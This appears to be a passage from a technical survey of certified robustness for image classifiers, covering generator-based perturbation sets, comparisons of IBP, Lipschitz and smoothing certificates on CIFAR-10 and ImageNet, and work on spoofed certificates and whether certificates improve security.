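Mirman, Gehr and Vechev make the problem easier in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) by restricting the codes to a line segment. An encoder computes codes for a photograph of a face and for its mirror image. Decoding the points between these codes produces images of the head turning from one side to the other. They use their program, ApproxLine, to try to prove that a classifier's output for an attribute such as baldness stays the same throughout the turn.

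The generator maps a straight line of codes to a curve of images. Suppose an image has three pixels and the generator moves a dot from left to right, from (1, 0, 0) through (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). The average of the first and last images is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has two faint dots and is not on the curve. Any convex set that contains the curve also contains this average. For faces, the average is an overlay of two heads. The box that interval arithmetic uses is larger than the smallest such set, and includes the blank image (0, 0, 0) and the all-white image (1, 1, 1). The classifier may give such images any label, so a bound that has to cover them is usually too loose to certify the images on the curve.

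ApproxLine avoids this by tracking the curve in pieces. A linear layer maps a segment to another segment, so computing the new endpoints is enough. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever a neuron's input crosses zero, so ApproxLine splits it at those points. Doing this through every layer gives an exact result, but a good generator can produce more pieces than fit in memory. ApproxLine therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes that contain them, applies interval arithmetic to the boxes, and keeps the longer pieces exact.

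Mirman and colleagues give an example in which a generator produces two-pixel images along a chain of four straight pieces through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The first three pieces come from 60% of the code segment and the last from the other 40%. A ReLU layer splits two of the pieces, making six. ApproxLine encloses five of them in a box where h₁ lies in [0, 1] and h₂ in [2, 4.5]. The sixth runs from (1, 4.5) to (3.5, 2).

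Suppose the classifier outputs "bald" when h₂ exceeds h₁. This is true everywhere in the box. On the remaining piece, h₂ − h₁ falls linearly from 3.5 to −1.5, so the output is "bald" for the first 70% of the piece and not for the rest.

### Deterministic and probabilistic bounds

A deterministic certificate from ApproxLine means that the answer is the same for every code on the segment. The example has no such certificate because the answer changes. The program can still bound the probability of "bald" for a code drawn uniformly from the segment. Here that probability is exactly 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%. If the box had crossed the decision boundary, the program could not have determined how much of the box's 60% lay on each side, and the bounds would have been 28% and 88%.

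These bounds have no failure probability, unlike a certificate from randomised smoothing. The probability they bound is over where the code lies on the segment, so an attacker who can choose the code can always pick one from the other 12%.

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young". The decoder and classifier together had almost 100,000 neurons. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, they bounded the average share of the segment for each pair on which the classifier's answers stayed the same. The upper and lower bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average and took under 30 seconds to compute. The exact method often ran out of memory, and a fast convex method proved nothing. On 100 pairs of MNIST digits, two convex methods with greater precision proved nothing either. The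 exact method succeeded there but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

The deterministic results come from single images. For one face and its mirror image, the predictions for at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same throughout the turn. For another face, to which the generator gradually added a moustache, at least 30 provably stayed the same. The prediction for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that segment.

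### GCert

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) objects that a line between two codes may not represent the intended change. The faces between two poses might also change gender, and the images between a digit and a copy rotated by 30° might include one rotated by 90°. The method also needs a second image to define the end of the line, and that image may not exist.

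Their framework, GCert, starts from one code and moves it in a direction that stands for one kind of change. This places two requirements on the generator:

- **Independence.** Moving along one direction must change only one property, such as hair colour. GCert looks for such directions in the generator's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each pixel responds to small changes in the code. A matrix decomposition separates the directions that alter the image and makes them orthogonal.
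- **Continuity.** The distance between two images, measured by how much their content differs, must be at most C times the distance between their codes and at least 1/C times it, for some constant C. GCert encourages this with an extra penalty in training, which pulls the image at an intermediate code towards a weighted average of the images at the two ends.

The penalty alone would favour the ghostly overlays that ApproxLine avoids, so the generator's ordinary training loss has to keep the images realistic. Training satisfies the requirements only approximately. In 10,000 checks of continuity on shifts, rotations, scalings and shears, Yuan and colleagues found no intermediate image that had changed more than the image at the end of the segment. This is good evidence that the segments do not overshoot, but it does not show that they contain every real rotation.

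The same gap affects a comparison with DeepG, a verifier that works from the rotation formula. For 100 MNIST images and rotations of up to 30°, the range of possible values for a pixel averaged 0.075 wide with GCert and 0.120 with DeepG. DeepG's ranges are wider partly because they are approximate, but they cover every true rotation, while GCert's cover only the rotations its generator produces.

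GCert supplies the segment, and an existing verifier does the rest. Yuan and colleagues report three main applications:

- They used an exact verifier on four MNIST classifiers, with 100 test images. The average rotation up to which the prediction provably stayed the same was 41.1° for the weakest classifier and 72.3° for the best one trained without rotated, shifted or rescaled digits. Adding such digits to the training data raised it to 90.0°. Each proof took less than four seconds.
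- They bounded the share of generated changes that left a face-matching network's answer the same, using 100 pairs of CelebA photographs. It was between 97.6% and 100% for changes of pose, but only between 60.3% and 69.7% for changes to the eyes, such as closing them or adding glasses.
- They certified the steering decisions of a driving network on 500 road images with artificial weather. With light rain, 97.5% of the certifications succeeded, and with heavy rain 70.9%. For fog, the figures were 96.2% and 61.7%. This verifier was incomplete, so some failures may be due to loose bounds.

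### Learning the set from pairs of images

A segment covers one change at a time. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn a whole ball of changes from pairs that consist of an image x and an altered version x̃. They use a conditional variational autoencoder, whose decoder receives the original image as well as a code. Another network predicts from x alone the mean μ(x) and spread σ(x) of the codes for plausible changes. The perturbation set is

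{G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)u) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε},

where σ(x) multiplies u coordinate by coordinate.

Wong and Kolter require this set to contain an image within a stated error of x̃, so that the set is a useful stand-in for real changes. They prove that successful training ensures it contains such an image. During training, the encoder proposes a distribution of codes for each pair. If the squared distance between the decoded image and x̃ averages 0.9 over these codes, and 90% of the codes lie in the ball, then at least one code in the ball must decode to an image whose squared distance from x̃ is at most 1. Otherwise, the codes in the ball alone would push the average above 0.9. Training also keeps the KL divergence between the encoder's codes and the predicted ones low, which limits how large the ball has to be.

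The theorem applies to pairs on which the autoencoder has low error, so the error has to be measured on new pairs. For CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and blur, the average error on the test set was 0.005. If this is the mean squared error per colour value, the nearest generated image is typically at an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9 from the real one. The two images may look alike, but this distance is much larger than the radius that most pixel-based certificates cover. A proof for the generated images therefore does not automatically extend to the real corrupted image.

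Wong and Kolter certified classifiers over these sets by randomised smoothing. They added Gaussian noise to u instead of to the pixels, and took a vote of the classifier's predictions on the resulting images. Radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 contain the codes of a quarter, half and three quarters of the corruptions in a validation set, respectively. A radius of 3.9 includes most examples of defocus blur and JPEG compression. With σ = 1.22, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.1% at a radius of 2.7 and 15.3% at 3.9. With σ = 3.19, it was 39.4% at 3.9 and zero at 10.2. The 86.7% reported for this σ at 2.7 is identical to the clean accuracy and may be a misprint.

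The paper suggests that nothing could be certified at a noise variance of 10.2 because the noise pushes codes towards the edge of the set, which has a radius of 28. The noise typically pushes them far past the edge, since codes have about 500 coordinates and noise with σ = 3.19 therefore has a typical length of about 71. The paper's figure of 23 is the length for σ = 1.

This certificate is also difficult to use in practice, because the vote for an altered image uses the original x and noise around the code of the alteration, but a deployed system receives only the altered image. The system would have to recover x and the code, or take a different vote that the proof does not cover.

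The method also works for changes in lighting. Wong and Kolter used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, to certify a network that labels the material at every pixel. At a radius that contains half of the lighting changes, 12.4% of pixels had a certified correct label. Accuracy without an attack was also low, at 30.7%.

### Deterministic proofs for learned shifts

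Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the smoothing vote with a deterministic proof about the classifier itself. Their generators have the same design as those of Wong and Kolter. The main obstacle is the sigmoid in the generator's last layer, which keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1, because many exact verifiers handle only piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU.

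Their method first bounds each sigmoid from above and below by straight lines and runs an exact verifier on the result. If the verifier finds no counterexample, the proof is complete. If it finds one, the program runs it through the real network to check whether it is genuine, which would refute robustness. If it is not genuine, the lines are too loose at that point, so the program adds a bound made of two straight pieces that excludes it and runs the verifier again. Refining the bounds only where necessary keeps the problem small.

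For MNIST digits under shear, which slants them, the average provable radius over 100 images was 0.104 with linear bounds alone, 0.139 with branch and bound, and 0.157 with the new refinement. These figures are for one pairing of generator and classifier, but the refinement also helped in the other nine pairings tested.

The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified images Wu and colleagues could certify within 20 minutes each.

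| Dataset | Change | Radius 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the radius is measured in units of σ(x), which differs between generators. A radius of 0.2 may be a strong shear under one generator but a slight change of brightness under another.

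Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on 500 MNIST images under shear. At a radius of 0.1, they certified 62.4% of the images after ordinary training, 73.8% after adversarial training on pixel perturbations, and 86.6% after training on images with learned shifts. A fourth method, which aims to find features that stay reliable across datasets, reached only 37.0%. Its accuracy on generated images was close to the adversarially trained network's (78.7% against 79.5%), so ordinary accuracy on shifted images is a poor guide to certified robustness.

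The shear test became a benchmark in the annual verification competition, as *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describe.

### What the generator leaves out

These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce from the chosen codes, and even a kind of change it has learned can fall outside this set. Codes of ten numbers can produce at most a ten-dimensional surface of images, so changing one pixel slightly will usually move an image off it. The original image may be missing too, because an autoencoder reproduces it only approximately. One remedy is to add a small pixel perturbation to the generator's output and certify both changes together, but this makes verification harder.

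The set can also include images that it should not. At the largest radius that Wong and Kolter used for lighting, attacks began to produce dark shadows that hid the objects. If a classifier fails on such an image, the failure may be due to the generator.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generator limits the guarantee. They note that a failed proof yields a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Counterexamples help to find unrealistic images in the set, but a successful proof does not reveal realistic images that are missing from it. Wu and colleagues therefore want people to check the learned shifts as well.

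Yuan and colleagues argue that no verifier gives assurance about properties it has not checked, so users should not be misled. They add that users can retrain the generator on whatever change concerns them, usually with only a few dozen images. This works for changes that users have thought of. However, it is harder to check whether a generator covers a given image than whether an ℓ2 ball does. The ball has an exact definition, so anyone can compute whether the image lies inside it. For a generator, one must search for a code that produces the image, and a failed search does not prove that no such code exists.

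### Global robustness

A generator can also supply the original images. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) use this in *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* to define robustness for a whole class instead of one test image at a time. They draw a code z at random and ask whether the classifier gives the right label to G(z′) for every z′ within ε of z. The classifier is globally robust if, for every class, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

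To estimate this probability, one can draw many codes and verify the region around each. If 10,000 independent codes all passed, one could be 99.9% confident that the true probability is at least 99.93%. However, Fijalkow and Gupta found that one check took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, even for small networks. At one minute each, 10,000 checks would take about a week. They therefore searched for counterexamples instead of certifying global robustness, and found some in under a minute.

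A simpler measure is the share of generated digits that a classifier labels correctly. Three MNIST classifiers with ordinary training all scored about 99.8% on the usual test set. On digits from a generator trained with rotated, sheared and shifted examples, they scored between 92.8% and 93.8%. Training the classifiers on such examples as well raised their scores on the generated digits to between 95.2% and 97.7%.

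Some of a classifier's errors on generated digits come from flaws in the digits themselves. When five people examined 100 digits from a generator, four of the digits were unrecognisable or misidentified. The result also depends on the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection and got similar scores from both. This suggests that the particular training images matter little, but both halves came from the same collection, so both generators could miss the same kinds of handwriting.

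## How the guarantees compare

The methods in the earlier sections give different guarantees under different conditions. In the table, a run is one pass of an input through the network. The fifth column shows what happens when the learned distribution differs from the real one.

| Family | Perturbation set | What must be true | Guarantee | If the learned distribution is wrong | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
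| Interval bounds, CROWN, branch and bound | ℓ∞ ball or another box; CROWN also handles ℓ2 balls | The bounds cover the deployed weights, preprocessing and rounding | Deterministic | No effect, because the proof uses no such distribution | About two runs for IBP; often a limit of 1,000 seconds for branch and bound |
| Lipschitz constant | Usually an ℓ2 ball | The constant is a proven upper bound, with an allowance for rounding | Deterministic | No effect, as above | One run |
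| Randomised smoothing | ℓ2 ball | The noise is Gaussian, the votes are independent, and the deployed system also votes | Probabilistic, often with α = 0.1% | No effect, as above | 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | ℓ2 ball | As for smoothing | Probabilistic | Fewer correct labels and smaller radii, but valid certificates | 10,000 to 100,000 runs of both networks; 40 million diffusion runs for DensePure |
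| Analysis by Synthesis | ℓ2 ball | The search finds the best code for every class | Deterministic in theory, an estimate in practice | More wrong labels, but no effect on the proof | 8,000 codes and 50 gradient steps per class |
| Smoothed diffusion classifier | ℓ2 ball | As for smoothing | Probabilistic | Fewer correct labels and smaller radii, but valid certificates | 10 to 100 million runs for ten classes |
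| Gaussian mixture on a pretrained encoder | ℓ2 ball | The encoder has a proven Lipschitz bound near the input | Deterministic with such a bound, an estimate with CLEVER | No effect on the radius for one input; certified accuracy predicted from the model may be too high | 2.7 minutes on ImageNet |
| Quick test tuned on clean images | ℓ2 ball | Later clean inputs come from the same source as the tuning images | On average over inputs | The test learns no distribution, but a change of source can break the guarantee | 51 runs |
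| Changes defined by a generator | Images generated from codes near the original's | A sound method covers the generator and classifier together | Deterministic, or probabilistic with smoothing | The proof holds but may cover the wrong images | Seconds to 20 minutes |

Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others. A bad denoiser or generative classifier lowers certified accuracy on a labelled test set, so measuring that accuracy exposes the problem. A generator that cannot produce dense fog may still give a high share of successful proofs, so a high share does not show that the generator covers dense fog. The quick test can also fail unnoticed if the source of the images changes and nobody checks the test against fresh examples.

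### How the cost grows

Running a network with l layers of w neurons once takes on the order of lw² operations. According to Li and colleagues, interval and Lipschitz bounds also take on the order of lw² operations, linear bounds such as CROWN take lw³, smoothing with S votes takes S·lw², and complete methods can take 2^(lw). Ignoring constants, CROWN on a network 10,000 neurons wide therefore takes about as much computation as smoothing with 10,000 votes. In their survey, linear bounds scale to Tiny ImageNet and smoothing scales to full-size ImageNet.

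Emmanouilidis and colleagues list 36.5 minutes per ImageNet image for DensePure and 25.6 for one-step denoising. DensePure's full procedure runs the diffusion model 400 times as often as one-step denoising, so they probably timed a much lighter version of DensePure.

The heavy computation needed for certification also limits how well researchers can test a method. Hu and colleagues point out that most studies of smoothing certify at most 1,000 test images. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers using IBP training should aim for networks that quick methods can verify, instead of relying on ever longer time limits.

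### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

IBP results usually concern ℓ∞ balls and smoothing results ℓ2 balls, so comparing them requires converting one into the other. The smallest ℓ2 ball that contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has radius ε√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so √d is about 55.4. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 therefore requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, and 8/255 requires 1.74. A smoothing certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2.3/255.

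Converting an ℓ∞ certificate into an ℓ2 certificate is far less useful than the reverse. An ℓ2 perturbation can put its whole length into a single colour value, so an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 covers an ℓ2 ball of radius only 2/255, or 0.0078. To cover an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, the ℓ∞ certificate would have to hold even if every colour value changed by up to 111 of the 255 steps, which is enough to turn almost any image nearly grey.

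Comparing the methods on the ℓ∞ scale puts ℓ2 certificates at a disadvantage, because they also cover many perturbations that an ℓ∞ attacker cannot use. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435 has about 10^966 times the volume of the largest ℓ∞ ball inside it, but the loss in radius can be much smaller. For the linear classifier, the true ℓ∞ radius is |s|/‖w‖₁, and converting the ℓ2 radius gives |s|/(√d·‖w‖₂). The two are equal if all the weights have the same size. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, the converted radius is about 80% of the true one. If only one weight is nonzero, the converted radius is 55 times too small.

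### CIFAR-10 at two radii

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison of this kind in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* and introduced SmoothAdv, which trains the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed vote.

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for some of the best results in each family. For the ℓ2 methods, it uses the smallest published radius that covers the ℓ∞ ball. The exception is LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, whose largest published radius, 108/255 (0.424), covers only 1.95/255 in ℓ∞ distance. A dash means the source gives no suitable figure.

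| Method | Original certificate | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP training with a teacher (AD-CERT) | ℓ∞ | 65.1 | 35.8 |
| IBP-based training, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 64.5 | 35.4 |
| Lipschitz network SortNet, with generated images | ℓ∞ | – | 41.8 |
| Lipschitz network LipNeXt, with generated images | ℓ2 | 55.8 | – |
| SmoothAdv | ℓ2 | 58 | 24 |
| SmoothAdv with extra data | ℓ2 | 63 | 25 |
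| Diffusion denoiser with varying noise (dual smoothing) | ℓ2 | 45.3 | 8.8 |
| Smoothed diffusion classifier (APNDC) | ℓ2 | 70.7 | – |

At 2/255, the smoothed diffusion classifier of Chen and colleagues scores 5.6 points higher than the best IBP-trained network, even though its certificate covers a much larger set. At 8/255, SortNet comes first and IBP second, and the best smoothing result is about 11 points below IBP.

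We estimate that smoothing falls behind IBP training at an ℓ∞ radius between 4.6/255 and 5.8/255. A network trained with IBP for a radius of 8/255 certifies at least 35.8% of images at that radius and every smaller one. The best SmoothAdv results are 40% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6/255, and 34% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.25, which covers 5.8/255. The exact crossover is uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, which would move it to a larger radius, but IBP training for an intermediate radius would move it to a smaller one.

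Smoothing does badly at 8/255 because it needs so much noise. To certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.5, the winning label needs at least 99.97% of the votes. With σ = 1 it needs only 95.9%, but the noise hides much of the image. Even with a denoiser, the dual method of Sun and colleagues certified only 8.8% of images at a radius of 1.75, and a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 7.3%, both well below SmoothAdv. The diffusion classifier might do better, but Chen and colleagues report no results beyond a radius of 1.0, where it certified 38.2%.

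Against an attacker limited in ℓ2 distance, smoothing has the highest certified accuracy at small radii. The diffusion classifier certified 82.2% of images at a radius of 0.25, while LipNeXt certified 81.7% at a smaller radius of 0.14. But LipNeXt needs only one run per image, compared with about 100 million for the diffusion classifier, and its certificates have no failure probability from sampling.

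The classifier of Emmanouilidis and colleagues would rank first at 2/255, with 78.2%, but the table omits it because its radii depend on an estimated Lipschitz constant.

### Larger and more varied images

Smoothing's advantage at small radii is greater on ImageNet. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 coordinates, so a guarantee at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.15/255. Chen and colleagues certified 38.3% of images at that ℓ2 radius with their diffusion classifier, and 26.6% with the original form of Gaussian smoothing, which uses a classifier trained on noisy images. The best IBP-trained network in De Palma's experiments certified 14.1% at the slightly smaller ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, so even the original form of smoothing certified nearly twice as many images as IBP.

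IBP compares better with Lipschitz networks. On Tiny ImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. LipNeXt reached 18.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which covers all ℓ∞ perturbations up to slightly less than 1/255. Neither result used generated images. The comparison puts LipNeXt at a disadvantage because its certificate also covers ℓ2 perturbations that the IBP certificate does not.

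On full-size ImageNet, Lipschitz networks are still far behind smoothing. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy with two billion parameters. Cohen and colleagues had reached 37% by smoothing in 2019, and DensePure, which also uses smoothing, reached 67.0% with extra training data.

### Why the comparison is only approximate

The test sets differ in size. Chen and colleagues used 512 images, which gives their 70.7% a standard error of about two points, compared with about half a point for a figure from all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The 5.6-point lead over IBP at 2/255 is therefore probably not due to chance, but the true lead could easily be three points or eight.

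Extra data can matter more than the choice of method. The 256-million-parameter version of LipNeXt certified 43.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 108/255 without generated images and 54.9% with them. For SmoothAdv, pretraining and unlabelled images raised certified accuracy by five points at a radius of 0.5 but by one point at 1.75. The IBP results in the table used no generated images, and these studies don't show how much such images would help.

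The networks also differ greatly in size. Kaulen and colleagues tuned networks with only seven layers. The LipNeXt in the table has 512 million parameters. Sun and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 50 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million and a small network that chooses the noise level.

Selection on test data inflates several of the figures. When Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings on separate validation images, the accuracies fell. Salman and colleagues report the best result from all their experiments at each radius, so their figures for 0.5 and 1.75 may come from different networks. The IBP figures for the two radii do come from separate networks. A single classifier used at both radii would probably have lower accuracy than either column shows.

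Sampling error is a smaller problem. With α = 0.1%, the expected number of false certificates among 512 images is at most about 0.5. Chen and colleagues took a small number of votes, which matters more because it reduced their certified radii.

### The gap to empirical robustness

*Lipschitz Thinking* reports that the best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 is about 74% accurate under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best certified accuracy in the table at that radius is 41.8%, which is 32 points lower. The adversarially trained network should also be at least 74% accurate at a radius of 2/255, because any attack within 2/255 is also within 8/255. The best certified accuracy at 2/255 is 70.7%, so the gap there is at least three points, and probably larger because the network should be more accurate under weaker attacks.

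Loose bounds on the certified networks explain little of the gap at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues used published settings to train one network at each radius with each of four IBP-based methods. They certified the networks with CROWN and then attacked them. All figures are percentages.

| Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.4 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
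| | CROWN-IBP | 67.3 | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| | SABR | 79.7 | 46.3 | 64.1 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.0 | 50.1 | 68.8 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.0 | 33.6 | 36.9 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.8 | 33.1 | 35.7 |
| | SABR | 51.7 | 34.5 | 38.8 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 | 32.3 | 38.1 |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. At 8/255, even a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy of any of these networks by at most six points, and none could exceed 38.8%. Their clean accuracy is also far below 74%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the accuracy lost in making a network easy to certify.

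At 2/255, better verification helps the newer methods much more. For MTL-IBP, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is almost 19 points, and branch and bound has closed about two thirds of a gap of this size on the original version of that network.

Another option is to certify an adversarially trained network directly. Li and colleagues report that complete methods have certified high robustness for small networks trained this way, but branch and bound certified almost nothing on the larger CIFAR-10 network that De Palma tested.

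### Spoofed certificates

A certificate does not guarantee a correct label or protect against changes outside its perturbation set. It also does not show that the input is clean, because an adversarial example can also be certified.

*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes large but visually subtle changes to an image, meant to produce both a wrong label and a certificate with a large radius. An image can change a lot in ℓ2 distance without looking very different. For example, brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 13 steps out of 255 moves it by 2.8, which is further than nearly all certified radii on that dataset.

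The paper calls such certificates "spoofed" but acknowledges that they are valid, because the classifier gives the same wrong label throughout the ball around the altered image. A large radius therefore does not show that the label is correct.

Certificates limit how close a spoofed image can be to the original. Suppose the original has a certified radius R, and the spoofed image has a different label and a certified radius R′. No input can have both labels, so the certified balls around the two images cannot overlap, and the images must be at least R + R′ apart. If both radii are 0.5, the attacker has to move the image by at least 1.0.

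A change of this distance can be invisible. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) concentrated their changes on particular regions of ImageNet photographs. They obtained wrong labels with larger certified radii than the correct class had, using changes too small for people to notice, and the attack also worked against DensePure. By the argument above, the perturbation must be more than twice as long as the original certified radius, or just over 2 for a radius of 1. Such a perturbation changes each colour value by about 1.3 steps out of 255 if it is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, or by about four steps if it is spread over a tenth of them.

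A system could reject every input whose certified radius is below some threshold r. An attacker who starts from an image with certified radius R would then have to move it by at least R + r to get a wrong label accepted, instead of just over R. This makes the system more robust, but it would also reject some clean images. With the diffusion classifier on CIFAR-10 and a threshold of 0.5, it would reject up to 29% of them. The threshold would still not stop an attacker who can make larger changes.

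### Do certificates make a system more secure?

Certificates can help an attacker. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used them to search for small adversarial perturbations. Their attack produced norm-minimising adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation size by more than 10%. They conclude that releasing certificates can reduce security.

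Certified radii save an attacker trial and error. If an image has a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker can start searching beyond that distance. If the search finds a wrong label at a distance of 1.2, and the altered image has a certified radius of 0.3, the attacker can move it back towards the original, to a distance of just over 0.9, and be sure that the label remains wrong.

Every example the attack finds lies outside the certified ball of the original input, so the attack does not break any certificate. Keeping the radii secret would hinder only some attackers. As Li and colleagues explain, work on certified robustness usually assumes an attacker who knows the whole network, and such an attacker can compute the radii. Secrecy matters more for a commercial service that returns a radius with every answer.

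Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), members of the same team, argue more broadly in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They describe a paradox of "detection without distinction", in which a certificate can rule out adversarial examples near an input but cannot show whether that input is itself adversarial. They also object that practitioners have no clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and warn that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect more protection than they get. They propose steps for addressing these problems and call on researchers to do so before people deploy the techniques.

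The CIFAR-10 results show the lack of criteria for comparing guarantees. Choosing between 65% from IBP and 71% from smoothing requires knowing the norm, the radius, the test set size and the computing time. The better choice would be different at a radius of 8/255.

Researchers who develop certificates tend to be more optimistic. Li and colleagues stress that a certificate holds against any future attack within its perturbation set, whereas attackers have repeatedly broken defences that had only passed tests. Kaulen and colleagues describe certified training as a way to obtain provably safe networks, and so expect no negative ethical consequences from their work. They add that their results may not carry over to other kinds of data or attack. That caveat answers part of the objection, but the phrase "provably safe" could give users the false confidence that Cullen and colleagues describe.

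Much of the disagreement depends on whether the attacker must stay within the perturbation set. If so, a certificate for the received image also covers the original. Cullen and colleagues are right that the certificate does not show whether anyone has altered the image, but the label is the same either way.

Some real disturbances are limited in size. Rounding colour values to 8 bits moves each by at most half a step, well within an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255. But someone trying to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter can change it as much as they like, as long as people still recognise it. A certificate means they have to make a larger change, but it does not prevent the attack.
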